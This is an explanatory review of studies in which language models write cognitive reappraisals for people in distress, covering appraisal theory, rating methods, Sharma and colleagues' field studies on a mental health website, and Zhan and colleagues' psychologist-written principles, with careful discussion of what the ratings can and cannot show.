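# Studies of cognitive reappraisals written by language models for people in distress

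## What cognitive reappraisal is and how its machine-written form is studied

Cognitive reappraisal means changing an emotion by changing how one interprets the situation behind it. A student who fails an exam and concludes that she is stupid feels ashamed. If she comes to think that she revised the wrong chapters, she feels less ashamed, even though her mark hasn't changed. People do this for themselves and for their friends, and therapists teach it in cognitive behavioural therapy, which targets the thoughts that prolong distress. Since 2023, researchers have also asked large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, to write reappraisals. Someone describes an upsetting situation, the model writes a new interpretation of it, and raters score the text for helpfulness, empathy and similar qualities. The new interpretation is called a "reframe", whether a person or a model wrote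 it.

A reframe can score well because it left the person better able to judge and handle the situation, or because it moved them to a view that the system selected and they never really weighed. A high rating therefore doesn't show whether the text empowered the person or steered them, which is the hard question about this research.

### Appraisals, and why Andy and Betty need different replies

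An appraisal is a person's reading of a situation, including who caused it, whether it is fair, and whether they can cope. Appraisal theories of emotion hold that this reading, more than the event itself, shapes what the person feels. *Large Language Models are Capable of Offering Cognitive Reappraisal, if Guided* (Zhan, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the idea with two invented people who have each been through a breakup. Andy thinks the breakup was his fault, so he feels guilt or regret. Betty thinks her partner caused hers and treated her unfairly, so she feels anger.

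A third character, Carol, wants to help both. She reminds Andy that a relationship needs steady effort from two people, not just from him. To Betty she suggests that the breakup could be a chance for personal reflection and growth. Both replies go after the same appraisal, responsibility, from opposite sides. Swap them and they do damage: Betty hears that she shares the blame, and Andy gets an invitation to brood over his faults. So a generally cheerful message makes a poor reappraisal, since it may miss the belief that produces the feeling. (Carol's replies also contain claims about relationships she did not live in. If Betty's partner really did treat her badly, the talk of growth passes over something true.)

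Responsibility is only one of many dimensions. Zhan and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that lists 47, and they use six. The other five cover whether the person thinks they can handle the practical consequences, whether they can cope emotionally, whether they control what is happening, whether the situation still needs their attention, and whether it fits their values.

### Where reappraisal sits among ways of managing emotion

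In his process model, the psychologist James Gross sorted the ways people regulate emotion by whether they act before or after the emotional response has started. *Suppression Benefits Boys in Taiwan*, a study of gender and emotion regulation, gives an example of each. Reappraisal acts early, as when someone thinks of a performance as a chance to learn instead of a chance to fail. Suppression, such as not crying when sad, acts late and doesn't change how the person interprets the situation.

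Reappraisal takes several forms. *Unpacking reappraisal* (Denny, Jungles and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two of them, reinterpretation and distancing. In the paper's exam example, a person might reinterpret the exam by thinking that it will probably go well and is not make-or-break anyway, or distance themselves by viewing it as an impartial observer would, as an ordinary part of a course. Across 32 brain-imaging studies of healthy adults, nearly all of them using unpleasant pictures, both tactics improved how people said they felt, with no significant difference between them.

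*Dealing with feeling* (Webb, Miles and Sheeran, 2012) pooled 306 experimental comparisons of strategies from Gross's model and found an effect of d = 0.36 for reappraisal and its close relatives. Here d is the difference between two averages divided by the spread of individual scores, and researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person who reappraised did better than about 64 per cent of the comparison group. Strategies that act on the emotional response had an effect of 0.16. Strategies that redirect attention averaged zero, because distraction helped and concentration made outcomes worse. Within reappraisal, taking another perspective had the largest effect (0.45), followed by rethinking the event (0.36) and rethinking one's own emotional reaction (0.23).

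These averages combine different types of measures, and the effect varied between them. According to a table in the textbook chapter *Emotion Regulation*, adapted from Webb and colleagues, the effect was 0.45 for self-reported feelings and 0.55 for behavior, and there was no significant effect on physiological measures.

Wang, Goldenberg and colleagues (2021) ran a newer and far larger test in the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, reported in *A multi-country test of brief reappraisal interventions on emotions*. They randomly assigned 21,644 people in 87 countries and regions to one of two reappraisal exercises or one of two control conditions. One exercise taught people to see the situation differently, with thoughts such as "there are simple things I can do to protect myself", and the other taught them to look for some good that might come of it. Everyone then looked at ten news photographs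 about the pandemic. Compared with the control groups, people who reappraised reported less negative emotion about the photographs (d = 0.39), in general right afterwards (d = 0.31), and about the pandemic itself (d = 0.24). The two exercises worked about equally well.

Of the three effects, the largest was for the photographs people had just practised on and the smallest was for the situation they were living through, which is the measure closest to a real personal problem. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that participants could guess the expected answer, because the experimenter taught them to think differently in order to feel better and then asked how they felt. To offset this, one control group also did an active exercise, reflecting on their thoughts and feelings as they unfolded, and reappraisal still had an advantage when compared with that group.

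The effect looks similar for everyday troubles. In *Effects of positive reappraisal and self-distancing*, an experiment on negative events from daily life, people who reappraised ended in a less negative mood (an effect of 0.47) and a more positive one (0.55) than people who only reflected, although a separate measure of emotional reactivity did not differ. Other studies report much larger effects, mostly because they calculate them differently. The effects in the picture experiment *Social good reappraisal as a novel and effective emotion regulation strategy* reached 0.95 and 1.62 because it compared each person with themselves, which removes differences between people from the calculation. Before-and-after results therefore should not be compared directly with results from randomised comparisons, since they are on different scales.

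People who reappraise can therefore be expected to report a small-to-medium improvement in how they feel soon afterwards. In nearly all of this work, though, the person who felt bad also did the reinterpreting, whereas a reframe comes from someone else.

### A reframe next to validation, reassurance and advice

Supportive messages do several jobs at once, and it helps to see the jobs apart. Take an invented case. Ines, a teacher, receives an email from a father who says she humiliated his son in class. He has copied in the head teacher. Ines writes to a friend: "Eleven years of teaching and apparently I hurt children. I can't face tomorrow." The friend could send any of these:

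- Validation: "A complaint like that, with your head copied in, would shake anyone who cares about their pupils. Of course you dread tomorrow."
- Reassurance: "It'll blow over, I'm sure. You're a great teacher."
- Advice: "Ask the head for ten minutes before class, and write down tonight what you remember of the lesson."
- Reframe: "What you have is one father's account of one moment he didn't see. Maybe a remark landed badly on one boy. You can repair that, and it's a long way from eleven years of hurting children."

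Emotional validation acknowledges that Ines's feeling is understandable but does not change her interpretation of the email. Reassurance contradicts that interpretation but gives her no grounds for a different one. Advice addresses the situation. Only the reframe gives her a reason to see the email differently, and it can do so only because it uses the details (one father, one moment, second-hand). Actual messages mix all four, which makes it hard to tell why a reader liked one.

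The mixture matters because its parts seem to have different effects. Jurkiewicz, McGarrigle and Oveis (2023), in *How to Improve Others’ Emotions*, paired 242 students who were strangers. In each pair, one student described a current source of stress to the other for six minutes over video. Afterwards the helpers rated how much they had tried to change their partner's thinking (reappraisal), simply accepted the partner's feelings (close to validation), and discouraged the partner from showing them (suppression). The partners rated their own emotions and how cared for, understood and validated they felt.

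When helpers used more reappraisal, their partners tended to feel more positive and less negative emotion, while acceptance had no such direct link. Yet acceptance was more strongly correlated than reappraisal with the partner's sense of being understood and cared for (0.30 against 0.20). The gap is small and the study is correlational, with only 121 conversations, but it is an early sign that the qualities people rate highly in a supportive message may not be the ones that change how they feel. Another caution from the transcripts is that helpers who scored high on suppression may well have meant to be kind, as in the sample remark "I mean I'm sure you did okay".

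Outside help does not always work either. Jurkiewicz and colleagues note that the recipient may not accept the new interpretation and may even feel offended or demeaned by it, perhaps especially when anxious or angry. Ginosar Yaari, Boker Segal and Tamir (2026) also caution in *Put Your Oxygen Mask on First* that attempts to regulate someone else's emotions can be ineffective.

### How a rating study is put together

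Before 2023, computer scientists mostly treated machine-written reappraisal as a text-rewriting task. In *Inducing Positive Perspectives with Text Reframing*, Ziems, Li and colleagues (2022) paid crowdworkers to rewrite tweets tagged #stressed in a more positive light without contradicting them. For example, "I'm such a lazy procrastinator" might become "I'm determined to learn better time management". They trained language models on the resulting 8,349 pairs and had people score the models' output for meaning, positivity and fluency. These scores did not measure whether the tweets' authors would have found the rewrites helpful.

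The later studies ask about help, and they vary in six respects that decide what their scores mean.

Studies differ in where the situation to be reappraised comes from. In a vignette study, the researchers supply it, so every participant responds to the same text, but none of them is actually upset about it. In an own-event study, participants describe something that happened to them. Zhan and colleagues took an approach between these two by sampling 400 posts from Reddit forums on anxiety, anger, parenting and COVID-19 support. The distress in those posts was real, but the people who wrote them were not participants. In a summary, "real-world situations" can mean either participants' own events or posts like these, which are not interchangeable.

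Researchers then give the model instructions, which can be a single line or several pages. Zhan and colleagues' simplest prompt asked the model to "help the narrator of the text reappraise the situation", and their fuller ones added guidance written by psychologists. They ran GPT-4 turbo and two smaller open models, from the LLaMA-2 and Mistral families, under several such prompts. They told all the models to be brief, which matters because a reader may mistake length for care. A result from a study like this applies to the model and prompt tested, and a newer model or a less careful prompt may do better or worse.

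In an own-event study, the person who receives the reframe can also rate it, and the score is a recipient rating. A layperson or expert who reads only the situation and the reply gives a third-party rating. A clinical psychologist can tell whether a reframe follows sound principles or contains something harmful, but has only a paragraph or two to go on about the person's life. The recipient knows that life, including the parts left out of the description, and can notice at once that a plausible sentence is false. But the recipient may also welcome a comforting sentence because they are in distress. It also matters whether the raters know that a machine wrote the text.

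The scales come fifth. Researchers word them differently, but four qualities recur:

- Helpfulness is the rater's overall judgement of whether the reframe does the person good. It is the vaguest of the four. One rater may mean "this would make me feel better" and another "now I know what to do".
- Empathy is how far the text conveys an understanding of what the person feels, and concern about it.
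- Validation, as a rated quality, is how far the text treats the feeling as understandable and legitimate. A reply can be warm and still fail here, as Ines's reassuring friend does.
- Specificity is how closely the reframe addresses the details of this person's situation. A rough test is whether one could send the same text, unchanged, to a stranger with a similar complaint.

Some studies also measure actionability, meaning how far the text gives the person something concrete to do. All of these measures describe the text or the reader's impression of it. Changes in the person's emotions and beliefs each require a separate measurement.

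The last issue is when to score a reframe. It is easiest to have raters do this straight after reading it, when any relief is fresh and nothing has yet tested the new interpretation. Ines's, for example, won't be tested until the next morning, in the head teacher's office. Even Wang and colleagues, with their very large sample, took all their measurements in one session. They did ask people how they expected to feel the following week, but that can't replace asking them again a week later.

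### Empowering and steering

Every reappraisal works by influencing belief, so if influence alone counted as steering, Carol and every therapist would be steering people. Empowering someone means leaving them better able to judge and handle the situation by their own standards, while steering them means moving them towards an interpretation the system selected, without their own assessment deciding the matter.

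If Andy checks Carol's remark against what he remembers of the relationship and concludes that she has a point, he has used his own judgement. If he accepts it because it is soothing and well put, and would have accepted the opposite remark just as readily, Carol has steered him, even if what she said is true and helps him sleep. Steering is hard to detect with a rating scale because a reframe that steers someone can still be true and bring relief. Some cases are a mix of the two, and others are neither, such as when someone reads a reframe, likes it and forgets it.

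In *User Perceptions of an LLM-Based Chatbot for Cognitive Reappraisal of Stress*, Bhattacharjee, Suh and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to build a chatbot that only asked questions and was instructed not to give advice or ready-made reframes. It led 100 employees of a large American technology company through eleven questions about a stressful situation of their own. Their average rating of how intense the stress was fell by 0.29 points on a five-point scale. The study had no control group, so it is impossible to tell how much of the drop came from the reappraisal and how much from pausing to write things down.

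The employees did use their own words, but the questions favour a positive interpretation. One asks how interpreting the trigger "as a challenge rather than a threat" could alter the person's response, and the next asks for perspectives that turn challenges into opportunities. An employee with a bullying manager would get the same two questions, even though "threat" may be the accurate word for her situation. The designers chose the direction of the new interpretation and left the employees to fill it in, so the fact that an employee typed it is weak evidence that it reflects the employee's own judgement.

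One of four observations that would be better evidence is ownership, the person's sense that the reframed account is their own. Researchers can ask about it directly, or watch whether people edit a reframe until it fits. Asking can mislead, because skilful persuasion also leaves people feeling that they thought of the new account themselves.

Endorsement after reflection means that the person still holds the new interpretation after some time has passed, after they have considered the arguments against it, and ideally after they have learned how the text was produced. This is harder to fake because the interpretation has at least withstood the person's own objections.

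A third thing to observe is whether people can later reappraise unaided. Someone who has learned from a reframe should cope better with the next upsetting event when no model is at hand, and better than a comparison group that never saw a reframe. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' last question, about how the change of perspective might influence future reactions, may encourage this transfer but does not measure it.

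People's freedom to reject a reframe depends partly on whether the design shows them alternatives and lets them say no and still get help. Wang and colleagues built some of this freedom into their instructions by telling participants that fear and sadness can be useful, and that each person should decide which emotions to reduce. Intentions to stay at home and to wash hands did not drop among those who reappraised. The freedom also depends on whether people use their own judgment, which a study could test by giving participants some reframes that fit the facts they described and some that subtly contradict them. People who reject the contradictory reframes are using their own judgment, but those who accept both kinds at the same rate probably are not, even if they were free to refuse.

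## Reframes offered to visitors of a mental health website

Mental Health America is an American non-profit whose website offers screening tests for mental illness and self-help tools. Ashish Sharma, then a doctoral student at the University of Washington, ran two studies there with colleagues from the university and the organisation. Visitors typed in a situation and a negative thought of their own, and a language model suggested reframes. The visitors were unpaid and had come to the site for their own reasons, so the studies are closer to real use than an experiment with paid volunteers. Visitors rated the reframes they received, and the consent forms stated that an AI generated the text.

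Both studies used GPT-3, an OpenAI model now several generations old. The papers first appeared in 2023, so the data come from about that time.

### How the model wrote a reframe

Sharma, Rushton and colleagues (2023) began *Cognitive Reframing of Negative Thoughts through Human-Language Model Interaction* by collecting 300 situations, each paired with a negative thought. Visitors to the site supplied 120 pairs, and the other 180 came from an existing collection in which crowdworkers had described both real and hypothetical situations. Fifteen mental health practitioners and clinical psychology students then wrote 600 reframes, two for each pair, and judged which of the two was more empathic, which was more specific, and so on.

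When a visitor enters a situation and a thought, the program converts them into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and finds the five closest pairs in this collection. It gives GPT-3 those five pairs with their expert reframes, followed by the visitor's situation and thought, and GPT-3 continues the pattern by writing a reframe. Showing GPT-3 the same examples every time had worked less well, because the model often failed when none of them resembled the problem it was given, such as an anxious person's racing thoughts.

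The researchers defined seven attributes of reframes to study what makes a reframe good. They illustrated these attributes with someone who loses a hackathon (a programming contest) and thinks, "I'll never become a successful programmer."

| Attribute | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Addressing thinking traps | Answers a distorted pattern in the thought, here the habit of predicting the future | "I don't know what the future will bring" |
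| Rationality | Rests on evidence for and against the thought | "Just losing one hackathon doesn't define my failure" |
| Positivity | Stresses the good side of the situation | Very high: "I'm going to win every hackathon from now on" |
| Empathy | Acknowledges the feeling | "It is okay to feel disappointed for not winning the hackathon" |
| Actionability | Suggests something to do, or is easy to act on | "I can continue to practice and participate in hackathons" |
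| Specificity | Addresses this situation and thought | "One hackathon doesn't define my failure as a programmer" |
| Readability | Is easy to read | "I'll do well in the future" |

The researchers use "empathy" to mean something close to emotional validation. The attributes also overlap. The examples for rationality and specificity are nearly the same sentence, so a reader who seems to like one quality may be responding to another.

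The researchers could raise or lower six of the attributes. To make a reframe more empathic, they showed GPT-3 five pairs of expert reframes, each with the less empathic one first, and had it make the same change to the new text. Reversing the order within each pair produced a less empathic version. Thinking traps needed a different method, because a reframe either addresses one or doesn't. GPT-3 wrote one reframe from examples that addressed a trap and another from examples that did not.

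They also needed to score any given reframe on each attribute. Some scores are simple: specificity is the similarity in meaning between the reframe and what the visitor wrote, and readability comes from a standard formula based on the length of words and sentences. Rationality is more elaborate. GPT-3 writes reasons why the reframe is sound and reasons why it is flawed, then reasons for and against those reasons, to a depth of three levels. The score for a reframe R, simplified a little, is

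$$RS(R) = P(\text{sound}) \cdot \mathbb{E}[RS(r^{+})] - P(\text{flawed}) \cdot \mathbb{E}[RS(r^{-})]$$

Here P is the probability that GPT-3 assigns to the word "sound" or "flawed" as a description of the reframe, r⁺ is the supporting reasons, r⁻ is the opposing reasons, and E is an average over them. A reframe scores well if the reasons for it are stronger than the reasons against it. But GPT-3 generates both sets of reasons from the visitor's short description, so a high score means that the reframe is easy to defend, though it may still be false.

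The scores' correlations with the experts' judgements were 0.68 for thinking traps, 0.65 for actionability, 0.45 for rationality, 0.43 for specificity and 0.33 for readability. Findings that depend on the more weakly correlated scores are therefore less reliable.

Before the model went online, three practitioners rated its output on a five-point scale. They gave it 4.11 for helpfulness, compared with 3.98 for GPT-3 given randomly chosen examples, so finding similar examples helped only a little. The model that Ziems and colleagues had trained to reword stressed tweets positively scored lowest, at 2.40.

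### What visitors chose, and what they rated highly

The month-long field study included 2,067 adults. Each visitor wrote down a negative thought and a recent situation behind it, picked the thinking traps that seemed to apply from a list suggested by the model, and then saw reframes. In one experiment, the program picked one attribute at random and showed the original reframe and versions higher and lower in that attribute, in random order. Visitors selected the one they found most relatable, helpful and memorable.

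Visitors chose among three versions of a reframe, so random clicking would give each about 33 per cent. They chose the highly empathic version 39.7 per cent of the time and the least empathic one 25.5 per cent. They chose the highly specific version 39.2 per cent of the time and the least specific one 27.4 per cent, a relative difference of 43.1 per cent. They chose the most positive version less often (29.6 per cent) than the least positive one (38.3 per cent). They also preferred the version with moderately complex language to those with very simple or very complex language.

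This is the strongest evidence in the paper, because each person compared versions written for the same problem and the attribute that varied was chosen at random. But the preferences are mild, as about six in ten people who saw a highly empathic version picked a different one. A rewrite that adds empathy may also add length or detail, and experiments that isolate validation or practical steps can better separate these effects.

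The result for positivity fits what the practitioners thought of the tweet model. Sharma and colleagues suggest that people who are already distressed may find a very positive thought hard to adopt. For example, the programmer who just lost a hackathon has evidence against the thought that he will win every one.

In another experiment, visitors saw a single reframe and rated it from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) on three outcomes: whether they could relate to it, whether it helped, and whether it would come to mind when the thought returned. The researchers compared the quarter of reframes that scored highest on each attribute with the quarter that scored lowest.

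More rational reframes were more relatable (3.91 versus 3.53). Reframes were more helpful when they addressed a thinking trap (3.39 versus 3.19), were more actionable (3.41 versus 3.20), or were more specific (3.42 versus 3.12). More actionable reframes were also more memorable by 0.27 points, and more specific ones by 0.22 points.

These differences are less trustworthy than the choices. The attributes were not assigned at random here, so people who received high-scoring reframes may have differed from the rest. For example, someone who describes her problem in detail may get a more specific reframe, and she may also be readier to work on the problem. Seven attributes and three outcomes also make 21 comparisons, and about one of them would reach the usual threshold for significance by chance alone.

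Visitors preferred empathic reframes when they could compare reframes, but Sharma and colleagues report no corresponding gain in helpfulness when people rated a single one. The contrast is only suggestive because the two experiments addressed different questions, but it is consistent with what Jurkiewicz and colleagues found in conversations between students.

Visitors could also flag a suggestion as inappropriate. They flagged 32 of 5,760, and the researchers found none of them harmful. Nineteen were too generic, eight seemed unrelatable, and five made false assumptions about the person's situation. The flags probably undercount such mistakes, since a person who gets a poor suggestion can ignore it or leave.

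### A tool in five steps

The second study used a longer exercise built around the same model. *Facilitating Self-Guided Mental Health Interventions Through Human-Language Model Interaction* (Sharma, Rushton and colleagues, 2023; final version 2024) illustrates the steps with a doctoral student whose research project has failed.

1. The student writes down her thought: "I'll never complete my PhD".
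2. She describes what happened: "My research project failed".
3. She names her emotion, stress, and rates its intensity as 9 out of 10.
4. The model ranks thirteen common thinking traps by how likely each is to apply, for instance catastrophizing at 70 per cent and fortune telling at 23 per cent, with definitions and examples. She selects those she recognises.
5. The model suggests three reframes, and she can ask for more. She picks one or writes her own, and edits it until she is satisfied.

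During the last step, the visitor can ask for more suggestions that make the reframe more relatable to her situation, help her work out next steps, or make her feel "more supported and validated". She can copy these suggestions, add them to her text, replace her text with them, or just take ideas from them.

The analysis covered 15,531 people aged 13 and over, divided among several experiments. The main results come from 1,922 of them. Of these, 67.64 per cent reported a less intense emotion at the end than at the start, 24.56 per cent reported no change and 7.80 per cent felt worse, mostly by one point. The average drop was 1.90 points on the ten-point scale. The reframe helped 65.65 per cent deal with the thought, by their own report, while 80.49 per cent believed it and 70.49 per cent expected to remember it.

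So some people believed their reframe but didn't find it helpful. The average helpfulness score was 3.33 out of 5. If two-thirds of people found the reframe helpful, the rest must have given it about 2 or less on average, meaning they generally disagreed that it had helped.

Visitors who started more upset (above 7 out of 10) reported a larger drop in intensity, 2.13 points against 0.95. Sharma and colleagues take this to mean that such visitors may benefit more, but high scores can drop further, and unusually intense distress tends to ease without help. These visitors also rated their reframes as less helpful than the calmer visitors did (3.09 against 3.49) and said they had learned less. If the reframe had caused their larger drop, one would expect them to rate it higher.

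The tool also worked better for some problems than for others. People with work problems rated their reframes 3.54 for helpfulness and worried parents rated theirs 3.69, against an average of 3.19 in this part of the study. Among problems that more than a handful of people had, reframes for hopelessness (2.66) and loneliness (2.74) scored lowest. Some visitors complained that the suggestions were superficial or too simple for complicated problems. It seems easier to write a balancing thought about a late report than about having no friends, when there may be few facts to support one.

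### Adolescents and the randomised versions

Visitors aged 17 or younger rated their reframes less helpful than average (2.87 against 3.19). They also found them less believable and memorable, and said they learned less from the exercise. Because younger visitors wrote more simply, Sharma and colleagues suspected that the language of the reframes was the cause. They had GPT-3 rewrite its suggestions in a more casual style for an American fifth-grader (about age ten), and gave the new versions to a random half of visitors.

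They tested other features in the same way, by giving them to a random half of incoming visitors.

| Feature given to half of visitors | People | Result, with the feature against without |
|---|---|---|
| Simpler, more casual suggestions, ages 13 to 14 | 148 | Helpfulness 3.17 against 2.77 |
| Simpler, more casual suggestions, ages 15 to 17 | 174 | Helpfulness 3.19 against 2.76 |
| Simpler, more casual suggestions, adults | 760 | No significant difference |
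| Question about the situation | 1,636 | Helpfulness 3.31 against 3.22 |
| Question about the emotion | 4,016 | Belief in the reframe 3.72 against 3.87 |
| Definitions, examples and tips on thinking traps | 1,850 | No significant difference |
| Option to request particular kinds of suggestion | 2,165 | Drop in intensity 2.19 against 1.77 points |

The gain for adolescents is the largest in helpfulness and appears in both age groups, though each group is small. Simplicity may not be the whole explanation, since teenagers may also have liked the tone. One rewritten suggestion, for a visitor who felt worthless, was "I'm still awesome and can do awesome things", which is simpler than the original but also more enthusiastic. The rewrites could also be longer and chattier.

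Asking people about their emotion made them believe in their reframe slightly less. The model didn't use the answer when it wrote its suggestions, and Sharma and colleagues think the question raised an expectation that the suggestions didn't meet.

The option to request more suggestions reduced emotional intensity by an extra 0.42 points but made no significant difference to the other four outcomes. Only 38.60 per cent of the people who had the option used it. If only they benefited, the extra reduction would be about 1.1 points each, more than half the average drop from the whole exercise. That is a large effect for an extra round of suggestions that left the helpfulness ratings unchanged, so some of the difference may be due to chance, or people may have liked having the option even when they didn't use it.

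Among people who requested suggestions, those who asked for next steps reported better results on all five outcomes than those who did not. Asking for a more personal reframe made no significant difference. The first result is only weak evidence about the effect of practical steps, because people chose what to ask for, and someone who wants to know what to do next may already be recovering.

### What choosing and editing do for control

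Visitors using this tool can edit a suggestion or write something else, and they get more suggestions only if they ask. Sharma and colleagues present this as a way of respecting autonomy, and it does leave more for the visitor to decide than a single finished answer would. In the first study, visitors chose the least positive reframes more often than the most positive ones, which shows that they used some judgement and didn't simply take whatever sounded most cheerful.

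The suggested reframes still limit what visitors are likely to conclude. In the first study's choice experiment, most visitors saw three versions of one reframe, so someone who picked the warmest was choosing a tone more than an interpretation. The second tool generated its suggestions separately to offer different perspectives, but the doctoral student's three are much alike. In one she will use the experience in future projects, in another the failure is a single step on her way to the PhD, and in the third she can still finish if she works hard. All three rest on the assumption that she should carry on, and none raises the possibility that she had poor supervision or that leaving might be sensible. She can write such a reframe herself, but without the tool's help.

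The thinking traps influence visitors in a similar way. The tool asks visitors how their thought is distorted before it shows them any reframe. Its percentages look precise, but the model's first choice matched the label in the test data only 63 per cent of the time. One of the thirteen categories is for negative feelings that involve no trap, but a visitor whose gloomy thought is accurate has to recognise that this category applies to her and choose it over any that the model ranked higher.

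Editing a suggested reframe is better evidence of a person's own judgement than choosing one, because she has to compare the text with what she knows and change what doesn't fit. But the headline percentages combine people who rewrote a suggestion with people who copied it. The survey also asked everyone, including those who copied a suggestion, whether they believed in the reframe they had come up with. This question didn't measure whether they felt the reframe was their own. *Rewriting the Self* (2026) examines users' perceptions of AI-mediated reframing.

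Too much help could also keep people from learning the skill that the exercise is meant to teach. Sharma and colleagues warn that a tool that does the work for people may remove the effort that makes them learn. In their study, 67.38 per cent said they had learned how to deal with negative thoughts, but they said so minutes after using the tool, with its suggestions still fresh in their minds. The researchers propose a better test, which is whether people later notice and revise a negative thought in daily life.

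### Who left, and what "helped" can mean

Of the 43,347 people who agreed to take part in the second study, 27,816 (64.17 per cent) left before the final survey. Sharma and colleagues cite dropout rates of 70 to 99.5 per cent for comparable tools, so this is low for online self-help. The main results are still hard to interpret, because they describe only the people who stayed.

Some of the people who left were probably just curious and closed the page at the first question. Others may have found the suggestions useless or become more upset as they described their problem, and a few may have got what they needed and seen no reason to fill in a survey. Nobody knows the proportions, and the figure of "two-thirds of participants" describes only those who finished. If the 1,922 people behind the main results are typical of everyone who finished, the share of all starters who felt better lies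 between about 24 per cent, if nobody who left felt better, and 88 per cent, if everyone who left did.

Dropout is less of a problem for comparisons between randomised versions, as long as similar people drop out of each. In the experiments on the extra questions, about as many visitors finished with the question as without it. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because the people who dropped out could still differ between versions even if their numbers were equal.

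Neither field study had a comparison group that didn't get the model's reframes. All the randomised comparisons were between versions of the tool, so they can show whether a feature improved it but not whether the tool was better than nothing. As with Bhattacharjee and colleagues' questioning chatbot, some of the relief may come from writing things down. Someone whose stress falls from 9 to 7 in five minutes has also named her emotion and spent a little time away from whatever set it off. She may have come to the site at her worst moment, when some improvement was likely anyway. When she agrees that the reframe helped, she is giving her own explanation of a change she noticed, and she can't know how she would have felt without the reframe.

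Sharma's doctoral dissertation, *Human-AI Collaboration to Support Mental Health and Well-Being* (2024), reports a later trial that comes much closer to the missing comparison. The trial randomly assigned people to three groups. One used the tool with AI suggestions, another used the same tool but had to identify the traps and write the reframes unaided, and a third received only reading material about thinking traps and how to overcome them. The two tool groups had to practise at least three times a week for four weeks, and a final survey followed in week eight.

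After the first use, people who received AI suggestions rated their reframes more highly than people who did not, but the effect was small (d = 0.18) and barely significant (p = 0.047). The ratings covered belief in the reframe, helpfulness, memorability and learning, much like the website's survey. On a separate measure of how strong the emotion still was and how firmly people still believed the original thought, the difference was 0.07, which was not statistically significant.

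The suggestions slightly improved people's opinions of their reframes, without a detectable further change in how they felt or what they believed. Much of the improvement on the website therefore probably came from doing the exercise, which both tool groups did. The trial doesn't prove this, because its participants had committed to weeks of practice, while the website's visitors had just happened upon a tool.

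Over the eight weeks, the group with AI used the tool somewhat more often (d = 0.13). Yet the two tool groups reported similar changes in depression and anxiety and similar skill at catching and revising negative thoughts, with differences of 0.06 or less. The AI's suggestions therefore didn't noticeably weaken or strengthen people's ability to do this for themselves. The people who had only the reading material, and no tool to practise with, reported less skill than both tool groups, and less hope, motivation and confidence about managing their thoughts.

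## Reappraisals written to psychologists' principles and judged by psychologists

People in distress did the rating on Mental Health America's website, but Zhan and colleagues had four psychologists read strangers' Reddit posts and rate the replies. For many of the replies, the researchers gave the models psychologists' written principles for a good reappraisal. They call these principles RESORT, short for "reappraisals for emotional support".

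The models in this 2024 study are old by now: a preview version of GPT-4 turbo from November 2023, Llama-2 with 13 billion parameters and Mistral with 7 billion. (Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and their count is a rough measure of its size.)

### Six sets of principles

Psychologists on the team wrote a short set of principles for each of six appraisals. They call each set a "constitution", a term AI researchers use for written principles that govern a model's behaviour.

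| Appraisal | Question about the writer of the post | Instructions to the model, in brief |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | Do they think they caused the situation? | Tell people who blame themselves too much that they are less responsible than they think. Kindly encourage people who did wrong and feel no responsibility to see the other side. |
| Coping with the problem | Do they think they can handle the consequences? | Have them work out what they control, divide it into steps like a to-do list, get support if needed, and enjoy crossing items off. |
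| Attention | Do they think the situation still needs their attention? | Have them consider whether it is worth their attention and, if not, turn to something easier and less stressful. |
| Coping with the emotion | Do they think they can cope emotionally? | Have them recognise what upsets them, find ways to reduce the feeling, and avoid whatever triggers it. |
| Control | Do they think they control what is happening? | Tell them whether they do, then guide them to face the situation, seek help or take a break. |
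| Values | Does the situation fit their values? | Acknowledge their values. If the situation conflicts with them, have them consider other people's perspectives. |

Much of this is advice. A to-do list changes what people do, but it changes how they see their situation only if it convinces them they can cope. A reply can therefore follow the principles closely but contain little reappraisal in the strict sense.

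Some of the instructions are also debatable. Many therapists think avoidance helps keep anxiety going, so an anxious person may do worse by avoiding every trigger. The principles for control have the model decide whether the writer can control the situation, "based on your (in third-person view) judgment". The model bases this judgement only on the post, and if it is wrong, a writer who accepts it will be misled about how much control they have.

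### One appraisal at a time, or one reply revised five times

In the simpler method, the model writes a separate reply for each appraisal:

$$r_d = M(P \oplus p_{\text{reappraise}} \oplus C_d)$$

Here M is the language model, P is the post, p is the request to help the writer reappraise, and C_d is the set of principles for appraisal d. The sign ⊕ means joining texts end to end. A post gets up to six replies, each aimed at one appraisal.

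The other method produces a single reply. The model writes a first version under one set of principles, and then revises it under each of the other sets in turn:

$$r_1 = M(P \oplus p_{\text{reappraise}} \oplus C_1)$$

$$r_d = M(P \oplus r_{d-1} \oplus C_d \oplus p_{\text{refine}})$$

The researchers reset the model before each revision and give it only the post, the latest version of the reply and the new principles. They ask it to address the new principles "while minimally modifying the original response", so each round tends to add something and leave the rest of the reply in place.

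Either method can include an extra step, in which the model states how the writer appraises the situation before it tries to change anything:

$$\text{appraisal}_d = M(P \oplus p_{\text{appraise}_d})$$

To assess responsibility, the model rates how responsible the post's writer feels from 1 ("not at all") to 9 ("completely"), or answers that the post doesn't address the question, and explains why. In the longest version of the procedure, the model makes this assessment, writes or revises the reply to fit it, and then revises the reply again using the principles. It follows these three steps for each of the six appraisals, so one short reply takes eighteen calls to the model.

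### A post about therapy that made someone more anxious

One post is by someone who has been in therapy twice a week for almost two years. They hoped to learn why they struggle, but instead they have realised how chaotic their childhood was, and the more they realise it, the more anxious they get. They ask whether anyone relates, and whether they may be "doing this therapy thing all wrong". The reappraisal is meant to change the writer's appraisal of attention, which is whether they need to attend to the situation further.

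Without the principles, GPT-4 turbo's revised reply was three sentences that presented the anxiety as a sign of progress and suggested discussing it with the therapist. When the researchers added the principles, the reply became much longer, and its parts match entries in the table above. It included the statement that "you're not to blame for your chaotic childhood" (responsibility), a question about whether the upsetting topics "deserve your energy at the moment" (attention), and suggestions to take small steps (coping with the problem) and celebrate each one, as in the to-do list.

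Some of this doesn't fit the writer's concern. They feared they were doing therapy wrong, and never claimed to be to blame for their childhood. The version with both the principles and the appraisal step addressed that fear by telling them that heightened anxiety doesn't mean they are doing therapy wrong. This is how the extra step should work, though it is only one example.

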